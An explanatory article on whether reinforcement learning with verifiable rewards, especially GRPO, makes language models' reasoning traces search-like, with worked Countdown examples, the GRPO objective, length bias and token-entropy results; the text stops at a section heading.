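# Does reinforcement learning turn chains of thought into search? GRPO and the structure of reasoning traces

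## Chains of thought, independent attempts and search trees

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before its final answer. Developers make such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kind of output that ended in a correct answer more likely. In the resulting working, the model often tries one approach, rejects it and tries another, sometimes many times. Computer scientists call the systematic version of this process "search", and they have a family of algorithms for doing it well. Researchers still dispute whether training on correct answers turns a model's working into search in that sense. The dispute is hard to follow without some older ideas about how to use computation to solve a hard problem.

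### The chain of thought

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a *chain of thought*, also called a reasoning trace or just a trace, as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. In their example word problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. With a chain of thought, the model writes that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11 before answering. Wei and colleagues got this behaviour without training the models to do it. They put eight worked examples in front of the question, and sufficiently large models wrote similar steps of their own.

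Wei and colleagues tested whether chains of thought help only because a longer output gives the model more computation before it answers. When models wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, accuracy was about the same as with no chain at all. Putting the chain after the answer didn't help either. So for these models, the content of the steps mattered, not only their length.

### Independent attempts

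A chain of this sort runs straight from question to answer, and an early mistake tends to make the later steps wrong too. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had already noted that language models had no mechanism for correcting their own errors. To get around this, they sampled 100 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems released with the paper, and trained a second model, a *verifier*, to judge whether a solution was correct. The highest-scoring solution became the answer. This method is called *best-of-N*, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of the verifier. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, probably because a larger set of samples is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

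Majority voting picks an answer without a verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains for each question and took the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct chains reach the same answer more often than wrong ones do. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM-540B, a large Google model. The method works only when answers come from a fixed set, so that a program can count matching answers. Best-of-N and majority voting are both still in use. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses best-of-N over 32 samples to test a new verifier and includes a form of majority voting among its baselines.

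The samples in all this work are *independent attempts*. The model produces each one from the question alone, and none has another in view. The usual yardstick for them is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n attempts at a problem (n at least as large as k), counting the c correct ones, and averaging this quantity over problems:

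pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. If 1 of 4 attempts is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − ¼)² gives about 0.44, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

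Pass@k gives credit for a correct attempt even if nobody could have told which attempt was correct; Chen and colleagues compare it to having an oracle pick the best sample. It therefore measures whether a model can produce a correct answer, which may not be the answer a user gets. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent draws, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so it does not cover several tries written one after another in a single output. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) uses "best-of-n" for the case where any of n attempts is correct, which is the same as pass@n.

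### Search run by an outside program

Independent attempts repeat a lot of work, since each starts from scratch even when many share their opening steps. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead arranged partial solutions in a *search tree*, where each branch is a different continuation of a shared beginning. The language model proposed next steps from a given partial solution and rated each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". A conventional program did everything else, including choosing which partial solutions to extend.

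Tree of Thoughts tested GPT-4 mainly on the Game of 24, where a player must use four given numbers to make 24. The program ran a breadth-first search, extending every surviving partial solution by one step and keeping the best five before going deeper. GPT-4 solved 4% of the games with a single chain, 9% with a majority vote over 100 chains, and 74% with the tree. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after their first step, or roughly the first three words, such as "4 + 9". The experiments date from May 2023, before reasoning models, so the 4% should not be taken to describe current models. The division of labour is still relevant, with the program holding the tree and the model working only on pieces of it.

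In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran twelve simple search strategies on arithmetic puzzles and wrote out each run through the search tree, including dead ends, as one long string. They then trained a small model (250 million parameters) from scratch on 500,000 of these strings. Although only about 57% of the strings ended in a solution, the model solved 51.27% of new puzzles, compared with 25.73% for a model trained only on optimal solutions. Search that a model carries out in one written trace, including failed attempts, is *in-context search*. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can learn to search when its training text consists of searches. They didn't test what happens without such text, when the only training signal is whether the final answer was right.

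### One puzzle, three traces

Gandhi and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle that recurs throughout this literature. The player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, and must use each number exactly once. When N numbers are left, there are C(N, 2) pairs and four operations for each pair. With four numbers, the player therefore has 24 possible first moves, then 12, then 4, for a total of the 1,152 paths that Qin and colleagues report.

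Take the numbers 2, 3, 7 and 8, with a target of 50. A straight chain of thought looks like this:

```
7 × 8 = 56      (left: 2, 3, 56)
2 × 3 = 6       (left: 6, 56)
56 − 6 = 50     Target reached.
```

A model that does not see the answer so quickly might write several complete attempts in a row:

```
7 × 8 = 56,  56 + 3 = 59,  59 − 2 = 57.  Not 50.
Start again.
7 × 8 = 56,  56 − 2 = 54,  54 − 3 = 51.  Not 50.
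Start again.
7 × 8 = 56,  2 × 3 = 6,  56 − 6 = 50.  Target reached.
```

Or it might keep the 56 and vary only what follows. This is a depth-first search, which pursues one branch to its end before it goes back for another:

```
7 × 8 = 56                (left: 2, 3, 56)
    56 + 3 = 59           (left: 2, 59)
        59 − 2 = 57       Not 50.
Back to 56, with 2 and 3 left.
    56 − 2 = 54           (left: 3, 54)
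        54 − 3 = 51       Not 50.
Back to 56, with 2 and 3 left.
    2 × 3 = 6             (left: 6, 56)
        56 − 6 = 50       Target reached.
```

(An exhaustive search would also have tried 59 + 2 and the like before going back. The example skips those so that the last two traces arrive at the same three results: 57, 51 and 50.)

The middle trace contains two *restarts*, which are new attempts from the beginning in the same trace as an earlier one. The last trace contains *backtracking*, which means returning to an intermediate step, keeping the work up to that step and continuing differently. The depth-first version takes seven operations, compared with nine for the version with restarts, because it calculates 7 × 8 only once.

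A restart can look like an independent attempt on the page, but it is conditioned on the attempts before it. If π is the model's probability distribution over outputs and q is the question, an independent attempt is drawn from π(· | q), while the third attempt in a series of restarts is drawn from π(· | q, first attempt, second attempt). This conditioning can help the model avoid repeating earlier failures, but doesn't guarantee it. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, treat a series of whole solutions as best-of-N written out in sequence. They reserve the term backtracking for the stronger ability to break off a line of reasoning before it is finished and resume from any earlier state. They argue that a model that can do both could carry out any tree search.

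A trace is search-like to the degree that it returns to intermediate results and continues from them in new ways. A straight chain never does this, and restarts do it only in a limited sense, because they always return to the start. Length is a poor guide to how search-like a trace is. Xiang and colleagues trained a model to write a varying number of full solutions in sequence, with no tree involved, and it wrote an average of 2.45 for the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark and 5.84 for the hardest. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* likewise attributes the length of many wrong Countdown traces to the model trying different ideas from scratch.

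Vocabulary is also a poor guide to a trace's structure. Adding "Wait, let me check that" after each line of the straight chain would introduce *reflection*, a passage that checks or questions earlier steps, but no branch. Deleting "Back to 56" from the depth-first trace would not change its structure.

The *branching factor* is the average number of different continuations tried from one partial solution, and it depends on how repeated steps are counted. The depth-first trace tries seven operations from five partial solutions (counting the empty start), for a branching factor of 1.4. The trace with restarts tries nine operations from seven partial solutions if each repeated step is counted separately, for a branching factor of about 1.3. But if an analyst treats its three copies of "7 × 8 = 56" as a single state, both traces produce the same tree, which no longer shows the difference between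 restarting and backtracking.

The word "backtracking" also covers different behaviours. Xiang and colleagues describe two training schemes in which the model writes a special marker for going back. In one, the model corrects only the step it just made, and in the other it always restarts from the beginning. A search algorithm may both undo a single step and restart in the same run. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a worked example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10. The search first computes 2 × 5 = 10 and tries two ways of using the leftover 3, but both miss the target. It then returns to the root and computes 2 × 3 = 6, where two ways of using the leftover 5 also miss. After returning to the root again, it succeeds with 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. The search kept its first step while it tried the two ways of using the leftover number, and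 discarded that step only when it returned to the root.

### How training enters

A *base model* is the result of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues this next-token training on a chosen set of examples so that the model imitates them. *Distillation* here means SFT on outputs from another, usually stronger, model. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses a brief round of SFT before reinforcement learning only to fix the format of the model's responses.

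In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions instead of imitating examples, a program checks the final answers, and only outputs that pass receive a reward. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*, where they applied it to a base model as the last stage of training, after SFT and then tuning on pairs of better and worse responses. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models and GRPO, which scores each output against others for the same problem, as its standard algorithm. Some researchers skip SFT and apply RLVR directly to a base model, which is called "zero RL". The order of stages matters because a model may have trained on plenty of backtracking, in its pretraining text or SFT examples, before it received any reward.

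### Three different trees

Claims that reinforcement learning makes a model "explore a tree" can refer to any of three objects.

The tree of possible continuations contains everything the model could write. Each node is the question plus the text written so far, and each branch is a possible next token and has a probability. Training changes these probabilities. Pass@k measures this tree indirectly, by estimating how likely k samples are to include a correct answer.

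A *rollout* is one complete output, including both the trace and the answer. Rollouts for one problem share the question and then diverge, so they can be drawn as a tree, usually one that branches almost immediately. This tree is the small part of the tree of possible outputs that training samples. A program can also create branches deliberately. Xiang and colleagues sampled 128 completions from each partial solution and used the share that succeeded to estimate its value. A single tree could use up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. In both cases, the model generates each rollout without access to the others.

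The written tree is the search tree within a single trace, like the depth-first example above. It may leave out alternatives the model considered. Qin and colleagues trained a small model on search traces with one intermediate step left out, and its accuracy was close to that of their model trained on solutions alone. This suggests that some of the search can happen without appearing in the text.

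The tree of continuations and the written tree can change in opposite directions. A model that answered every Countdown puzzle with the same depth-first routine would have a narrow tree of continuations but a written tree with many branches, while a model that produced a different straight chain each time would have a wide tree of continuations and a written tree with no branches. Evidence that training makes a model's samples less varied therefore does not show that its traces branch less, and sampling many rollouts during training does not by itself teach the model to write a tree. Whether reinforcement learning turns chains of thought into search is a question about the written tree, and researchers have answered it in roughly three ways.

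- The reward teaches the model to search, so that it learns to branch, evaluate and backtrack within a trace in ways the base model did not.
- The reward mainly selects among solutions that the base model could already reach, an effect known as *sharpening* because it moves probability toward outputs the model already preferred.
- The traces only look like search, because their reflective phrases and apparent changes of direction do little to determine the final answer.

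## How GRPO rewards a reasoning trace

The three views disagree about what *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) does. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced this training method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network alongside the language model. This value network predicts how much reward the model will end up with, and PPO counts an outcome as good only if its reward exceeds the prediction. The value network is typically about as large as the language model, and it is hard to train when only the last token of an output gets a score. GRPO drops the value network and compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of several rollouts for the same problem.

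### One training step

Training on a question q goes as follows.

1. The model writes a group of G rollouts, o₁ to o_G. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, each with at most 1,024 tokens.
2. A scoring rule gives each rollout a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from rᵢ and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*, Aᵢ.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Two further terms, a clip and a KL penalty, limit how far the model moves.

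In symbols, training maximises J(θ):

```
J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min( ρ_it · A_i , clip(ρ_it, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A_i ) − β · D_it } ]

A_i  = ( r_i − mean(r_1 … r_G) ) / std(r_1 … r_G)
ρ_it = π_θ(o_it | q, o_i,<t) / π_old(o_it | q, o_i,<t)
D_it = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1      (for the same token)
```

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and E averages over questions and sampled groups.
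- o_it is the t-th token of rollout i, o_i,<t is everything before it in that rollout, and |o_i| is the rollout's length in tokens.
- π_θ is the model in training, π_old is the copy of it that wrote the rollouts, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning.
- ρ_it is the ratio between the token's probability now and its probability when the model wrote it.
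- ε sets the width of the clip, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the clip stops the objective from growing once a token's ratio passes 1.2, so the batch no longer pushes that token's probability up. If the advantage is negative, the same happens in the other direction once the ratio falls below 0.8. The clip matters when a developer makes several updates from the same rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so π_θ and π_old were identical when it calculated the update and the clip had no effect.

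D_it estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. D_it is zero when the model and the reference give the token the same probability, and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Many later recipes, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leave the penalty out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason. The penalty keeps a model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, but a program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate on other text.

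*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model to score outputs. Training for later reasoning models switched to checking answers by rule. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the reward for DeepSeek-R1 adds a term for correct formatting to a term for accuracy. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops the formatting term because it can hinder exploration. Liu and colleagues use the simplest version, which gives 1 if the output contains the correct final answer and 0 if it doesn't.

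### Eight rollouts for one puzzle

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for the Countdown puzzle from the previous section (numbers 2, 3, 7 and 8, target 50), and two are correct.

| Rollout | Trace | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 8 = 56, 2 × 3 = 6, 56 − 6 = 50 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | The depth-first trace: 7 × 8 = 56, two dead ends (57 and 51), then the solution | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 7 × 8 = 56, 56 + 3 = 59, 59 − 2 = 57, then the answer 57 | 0 | −0.58 |
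| 4 | 7 × 8 = 56, 56 − 2 = 54, 54 − 3 = 51, then the answer 51 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5–8 | Other first moves, none of which leads to 50 | 0 | −0.58 each |

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (A program that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, would get +1.62 and −0.54.)

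A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are correct. If only one of the eight rollouts were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. If only one of the 64 rollouts per group in *DeepSeekMath* were correct, its advantage would be +7.94. An unusual strategy that solves a hard problem once can therefore strongly influence the update.

If all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. DAPO, a common variant of GRPO that *Reasoning Curriculum* uses, filters out such groups. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can't improve a model on a problem if the model never samples a correct solution, because it has no reward signal to learn from.

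### One score for every token

GRPO calculates the advantage once per rollout and applies it to every token in that rollout, so the advantage in the formula has no token index. In rollout 2, the dead end "56 + 3 = 59, 59 − 2 = 57" contributed nothing to the answer, but each of its tokens gets +1.73. In rollout 3, each token of the same calculation gets −0.58, and so does each token of the opening move 7 × 8 = 56, which was the right way to start.

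Useful decisions, detours and early mistakes that the model later corrects all share one score, which *TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a source of noise. The score is also a noisy measure of the trace as a whole. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, fixed the first, analytical part of a model's output on mathematics problems and sampled four completions for it. The variance in reward averaged 38.5% of the maximum possible for a yes-or-no score. The same reasoning quite often led to a right answer in one completion and a wrong one in another, but ordinary GRPO samples only one completion of each. The paper also shows, under some simplifying assumptions, that sampling more traces doesn't remove this noise from the advantage of any particular trace.

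*DeepSeekMath* also tried finer scoring with a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so the advantages of early and late tokens can differ. DeepSeek-R1 did not use a process reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports the hypothesis that answers in mathematics and code already provide enough signal, and that step-level scores give the model something new to exploit. Another remedy for coarse scoring is to make rollouts branch deliberately from shared partial solutions, which a later section covers.

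### What this means for branching

The objective does not refer to branching. Rollouts 1 and 2 earn the same reward, although one is a straight chain and the other is a search. Apart from side effects of the algorithm, backtracking can become more common only if it is correlated with correct answers.

Suppose a share s of the rollouts for a problem contain backtracking, and a fraction p_b of these succeed, compared with a fraction p_n of the others. The mean reward is s·p_b + (1 − s)·p_n, so the reward for a backtracking rollout exceeds the mean reward by (1 − s)(p_b − p_n) on average. This difference is positive exactly when backtracking rollouts succeed more often than the others.

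Comparing whole rollouts can be misleading, however, because a model has most reason to backtrack when it has already gone wrong. In a different group of eight, four rollouts might go straight to the correct answer while the other four take the same wrong turn. Two of those four backtrack, and one of them succeeds. The two that don't backtrack both fail. The mean reward is 5/8, so a correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.77 and a wrong one gets −1.29. The two backtracking rollouts average −0.26, even though the only rollout to recover from the wrong turn did so by backtracking.

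After the wrong turn, the update still favours backtracking. The rollouts that pressed on got −1.29, and the probabilities of everything the model could write next must add up to 1. If the update pushes one option down hard and another only slightly, the second gains probability. (Subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the expected update for the same reason, as Liu and colleagues derive in an appendix. The baseline shifts all the options at a given point equally, and an equal shift cancels out.) But the update also makes the wrong turn itself less likely, which leaves fewer occasions to backtrack. A model could become more inclined to backtrack after a mistake and still backtrack less overall, so a falling count of backtracks is weak evidence that the reward discourages them.

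### Credit from shared beginnings

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO automatically compares continuations from a common point, as in the previous example, whenever rollouts in a group begin with the same tokens. They argue that GRPO is then equivalent to training with a process reward model, even though the only real rewards are for final answers.

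The proof regroups the terms of the objective. If several rollouts share an opening, each token in that opening has the same context in all of them, and so the same probability. The rollouts' effects on that probability add up, and replacing each rollout's advantage with the average over the rollouts that share the token leaves the sum unchanged. A shared token therefore effectively gets a score based on how often rollouts that begin this way succeed.

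In the Countdown group, rollouts 1 to 4 all open with 7 × 8 = 56. Their advantages (+1.73, +1.73, −0.58 and −0.58) average +0.58, so if they word the opening identically, the update reinforces this good opening on balance, although two of the four rollouts penalise it. Rollouts 2 and 3 share a longer stretch, up to "59 − 2 = 57", and their advantages also average +0.58. Rollout 2 then goes back to 56 and gets +1.73 from there on, while rollout 3 gives 57 as its answer and gets −0.58. Here GRPO does credit the return itself, because rollout 3 reached the same point and did not go back.

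The equivalence depends on three conditions.

- The rollouts must match token for token from the very beginning. Two rollouts that both reach 56 but phrase it differently share no credit after the first different token.
- The objective must weight all tokens in the group equally, as DAPO does. *DeepSeekMath*'s formula divides by each rollout's own length, so rollouts of different lengths would push on a shared token with different force. Sullivan and Koller note that equal weighting is now standard in common training software.
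- There must be only one update per batch, so that the clip plays no part.

To find out how often rollouts overlap in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. With six rollouts per group, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had step-level structure. With 36 per group, all 1,100 did. These figures are weaker evidence than they sound, because two rollouts starting with the same word can be enough to give a group this structure. The share of each rollout's tokens that lie in a shared opening is more informative. Sullivan and Koller report that this share rose sharply as accuracy on held-out problems levelled off, and they connect this with other researchers' finding that a model's outputs become less varied during GRPO training. If that connection holds, the implicit credit is richest late in training, when the rollouts are most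 alike. Both runs used small models and a single dataset.

Step-level credit of this kind can also penalize good solutions. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, three of six rollouts share an opening. Those three earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the other three earn 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33 against a group mean of 0.42, so its effective advantage is −0.22, and the update makes the beginning of the best rollout less likely. Because three rollouts contain the opening, the effect is three times as strong as it would be if only one did.

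Sullivan and Koller tested this on a toy task in which a small language model chose left or right four times. One path earned 1, all other paths with the same first move earned −1, and the rest earned 0.7. Models trained with GRPO produced the best path early in training but never in the last 50 steps. When Sullivan and Koller divided each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that shared it, the models produced the best path 75% of the time in those steps. Both examples depend on graded rewards, though. When every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, an opening with a below-average success rate is a worse opening for the current model.

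The tree in this argument is the one formed by the rollouts, not the search tree written out within a trace. Once a rollout has diverged from all the others, its remaining tokens all get the same score again. In a trace of several thousand tokens, most of the backtracking probably comes after that point. Implicit credit can therefore teach a model which openings work, and sometimes when to backtrack early in a trace, but it does little to help the model distinguish useful from useless backtracking deep in a long one.

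### Longer traces without better search

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model related to R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and explore. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from a flaw in GRPO's formula, the factor 1/|o_i|, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length.

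Suppose one rollout has 100 tokens and another has 400. If both are correct, with an advantage of +1.73, dividing by length gives each token of the short one a push of 0.0173 and each token of the long one 0.0043. If both are wrong, at −0.58, the short one's tokens get −0.0058 and the long one's get −0.0014. The update therefore favours short correct rollouts and penalises long wrong ones less per token, so the model drifts toward longer wrong answers. The effect is the same whether the extra length consists of backtracking, restarts, repeated checks or filler.

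*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same diagnosis and supports it by comparing two simpler fine-tuning methods, one that trains only on correct responses and one that also trains on incorrect ones. The second produced longer outputs, as one would expect if diluting the penalties on wrong answers makes outputs longer.

*Dr. GRPO* (short for "GRPO done right"), a correction by Liu and colleagues, replaces the division by length with division by a constant. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the Countdown group become +0.75 and −0.25. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on competition mathematics with each method. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, this growth disappeared, wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter, and accuracy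 did not fall.

Response length rose along with reward both with and without the correction, so something else must explain some of the growth, and better search is one candidate. But the experiment shows that length alone can't be used as evidence of better search. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, even though the formula for PPO doesn't contain it. Two of the five belonged to projects that had reported long chains of thought emerging from reinforcement learning.

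Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a separate bias related to problem difficulty. It multiplies the difference between each reward and the group mean by 2 when half of the eight rollouts are correct, but by about 3 when only one is. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, very easy and very hard problems therefore get larger advantages than problems the model solves half the time. This is true of the rarer outcome in a group, such as a single success. But the average size of the advantage across all eight rollouts is still greatest when half are correct (1.00, against 0.66 with one success), so the division narrows the difference between hard and medium problems without reversing it.

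*What Broke & Why* still recommends Dr. GRPO for runs in which responses grow longer but accuracy stays flat. DAPO addresses the length problem by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, so that a token in a long wrong rollout is penalized as much as one in a short wrong rollout. Whether length bias could have affected a model therefore depends on which version of the objective its developers used. The bias also doesn't explain every difference between training on right and wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the two kinds of training and finds the same pattern in performance after switching to the corrected version.

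### Forks in the probabilities

Even when every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, some tokens have more room to change than others. If the model was almost certain to write a token, there was hardly any alternative for the update to promote or suppress. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this room with *token entropy*:

H_t = −Σ_j p_tj log p_tj

Here p_tj is the probability the model gives to the j-th entry in its vocabulary at position t. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more options. It depends on the distribution at each position, so the same word can appear at both high-entropy and low-entropy positions.

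Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, answer problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and calculated the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model was nearly certain of them. Only 20% were above 0.672, roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.693 with natural logarithms). The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. The paper calls the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens* because they tend to determine where the reasoning goes next.

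Wang and colleagues then trained base models with DAPO but used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each update. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 contest and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 contest than it did when trained on all tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points on each, and an 8-billion-parameter model about 1. Training only on the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse. The result was less clear outside the Qwen family. A Llama model also did better when trained only on high-entropy tokens, but its scores were so low that Wang and colleagues find the comparison less convincing. Restricting the update this way doesn't assign credit any more finely, since the remaining tokens in each rollout still share the same advantage.

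The forks were largely in place before training. Wang and colleagues took traces written by a trained 14-billion-parameter model and calculated the base model's entropy at each position. The 20% of positions with the highest entropy overlapped by 86.67% between the two models. Training mostly changed positions that were already uncertain, and it tended to raise their entropy. Sullivan and Koller, by contrast, cite falling variety in GRPO training. DAPO's wider upper clip may account for the difference, since it lets unlikely tokens gain more probability from each batch (the ratio can go up to 1.28, but down only to 0.8). The overlap is limited evidence because it was measured only on the trained model's text. The base model may be uncertain in the same places but unlikely to write such a trace itself.

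A fork in this sense is a set of options, and the trace contains only one of them. After "7 × 8 = 56", the model in the Countdown example could plausibly continue with 2 × 3, 56 + 3 or 56 − 2, so that position may well have high entropy. Rollouts 1, 3 and 4 each took a different option there, and all three are straight chains. Only rollout 2 contains a branch in the written tree, because its text later returns to 56 and continues from it in a new way.

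A reasoning trace can backtrack without high entropy at the point of return. If a model used the same depth-first routine on every puzzle, the entropy at each of these points would be close to zero. High entropy also doesn't always mark a choice between approaches, since the model may only be choosing between "thus" and "so". To find backtracking, a researcher has to match a later step to the earlier intermediate result it continues from, and token probabilities don't contain that information.

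## The case that reward teaches a model to search

On the first of the three views, a model has little tendency to search before reinforcement learning, and training teaches it to carry out a search procedure in its own text. The model reaches the right answer more often when it searches, so training reinforces whatever made it search. The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Researchers have since proposed a mechanism and proved that reward can produce search in very small models.

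### What changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, without any supervised fine-tuning first. They sampled 16 rollouts for each question and rewarded accuracy and format, regardless of what the reasoning contained. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the responses kept getting longer.

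To measure reflection, three experts chose ten words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

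These counts are hard to interpret. A text several times as long will contain more of almost any common word, including "but" and "however", even if no passage in it is more reflective. At step 8,200, the developers also doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The spikes in "wait" occur near that step, so the higher limit may explain some of them.

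The paper also prints an "aha moment" from a partly trained version of the model. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice, gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0, and later writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then restarts from the original equation and squares both sides again. The fourth-degree equation was correct and factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, so a trace that backtracked could have kept it and tried another way of solving it. The excerpt ends soon after the restart, too early to tell whether the new attempt went better.

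The base model may also have picked up this behaviour before the reward came in. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages in the base model's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning in a model that never saw a reasoning model's traces. But the comparison covers only accuracy, which can rise without any change in how a trace branches.

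DeepSeek also lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because the developers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether a step was correct. Any search that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned during this training came from a reward based only on the finished output.

### The search that finished solutions leave out

Xiang and colleagues use a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad to explain why imitating human solutions might not be enough. In the problem, a line rotates around one point of a finite set until it touches another, which becomes the new pivot. Contestants had to decide whether some starting position makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution is a few sentences long and requires no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work. The successful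 ones experimented with the geometry until they saw that the line should start by splitting the points into two roughly equal groups. The written solution opens with that choice, although a reader can't see the reason for it until later.

For hard problems, Xiang and colleagues therefore describe the origin of a solution like this:

```
question → z₁ → z₂ → … → z_K → (solution steps, answer)
```

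Each z is an exploratory thought that the finished solution omits. Textbooks print only what is inside the brackets, so a model that imitates them learns to write solutions from left to right, as if people found them in that order. This works for school algebra, where people do get the answer by following the printed steps. For hard problems, Xiang and colleagues want the model to write out the z's too, and they call the result a *Meta Chain-of-Thought*.

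A single trace can hold such a search, as the training strings in *Stream of Search* did. If written solutions leave the search out, a model could learn from reward what it can't learn from ordinary text. Xiang and colleagues point to o1, whose advantage over other models grew with problem difficulty. It also wrote much longer outputs, while the other models' solutions were about as long as human ones. That fits their thesis, but a long output could contain either a tree search or a series of fresh starts. Their training plan also begins with fine-tuning on written-out searches and adds reinforcement learning afterwards, so it doesn't rely on reward alone to produce search.

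### Why penalties lead to more attempts

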